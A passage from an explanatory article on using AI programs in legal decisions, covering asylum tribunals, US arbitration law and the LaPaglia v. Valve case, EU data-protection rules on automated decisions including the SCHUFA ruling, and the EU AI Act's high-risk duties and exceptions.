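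This argument is good for cases like his, in which both sides choose the process, the stakes are moderate and money can put a mistake right. It weakens as these conditions disappear. An asylum seeker doesn't choose the process, and money can't make up for being sent back to persecution. A long wait harms her too, but a tribunal can reduce delay by using software to organise her documents, find the relevant country reports and book an interpreter, without using a program to predict her result from past cases. Inconsistency among asylum judges is a reason to consider such a program, but also a reason for better training, a second reader and a proper appeal. A fair comparison would include the cost of these measures.

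Anyone who defends the program because it is consistent still has to show that its usual answer is better than the judges' varying ones, for example by having a panel compare them without knowing which came from the program.

### Legal duties

US federal arbitration law dates from 1925 and doesn't mention software. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a court might not enforce an award if no human signed off on it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute in 2024, before the AAA launched its own tool. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the accusation or on how much an arbitrator may delegate. In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks that a complete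 ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Having a person sign off on the decision doesn't necessarily avoid this rule. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A tribunal whose officials nearly always adopt a program's result could face the same argument.

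The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. It does the same for similar tools in arbitration when the result has legal effects for the parties, for systems that assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits, and for those that help officials examine asylum applications. The main duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027.

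From then on, developers must examine their training data for possible bias, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't say what the developer of a tribunal's system should compare its outputs with, so a developer might try to meet this requirement by reporting agreement with past decisions.

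The high-risk list also has an exception relevant to tools like the one in Jiangsu. A listed system can avoid the high-risk classification if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A European court could therefore use a program to check its judges' finished decisions against their past ones, even if the past ones were wrong, under much lighter rules than those for a program that drafts decisions.
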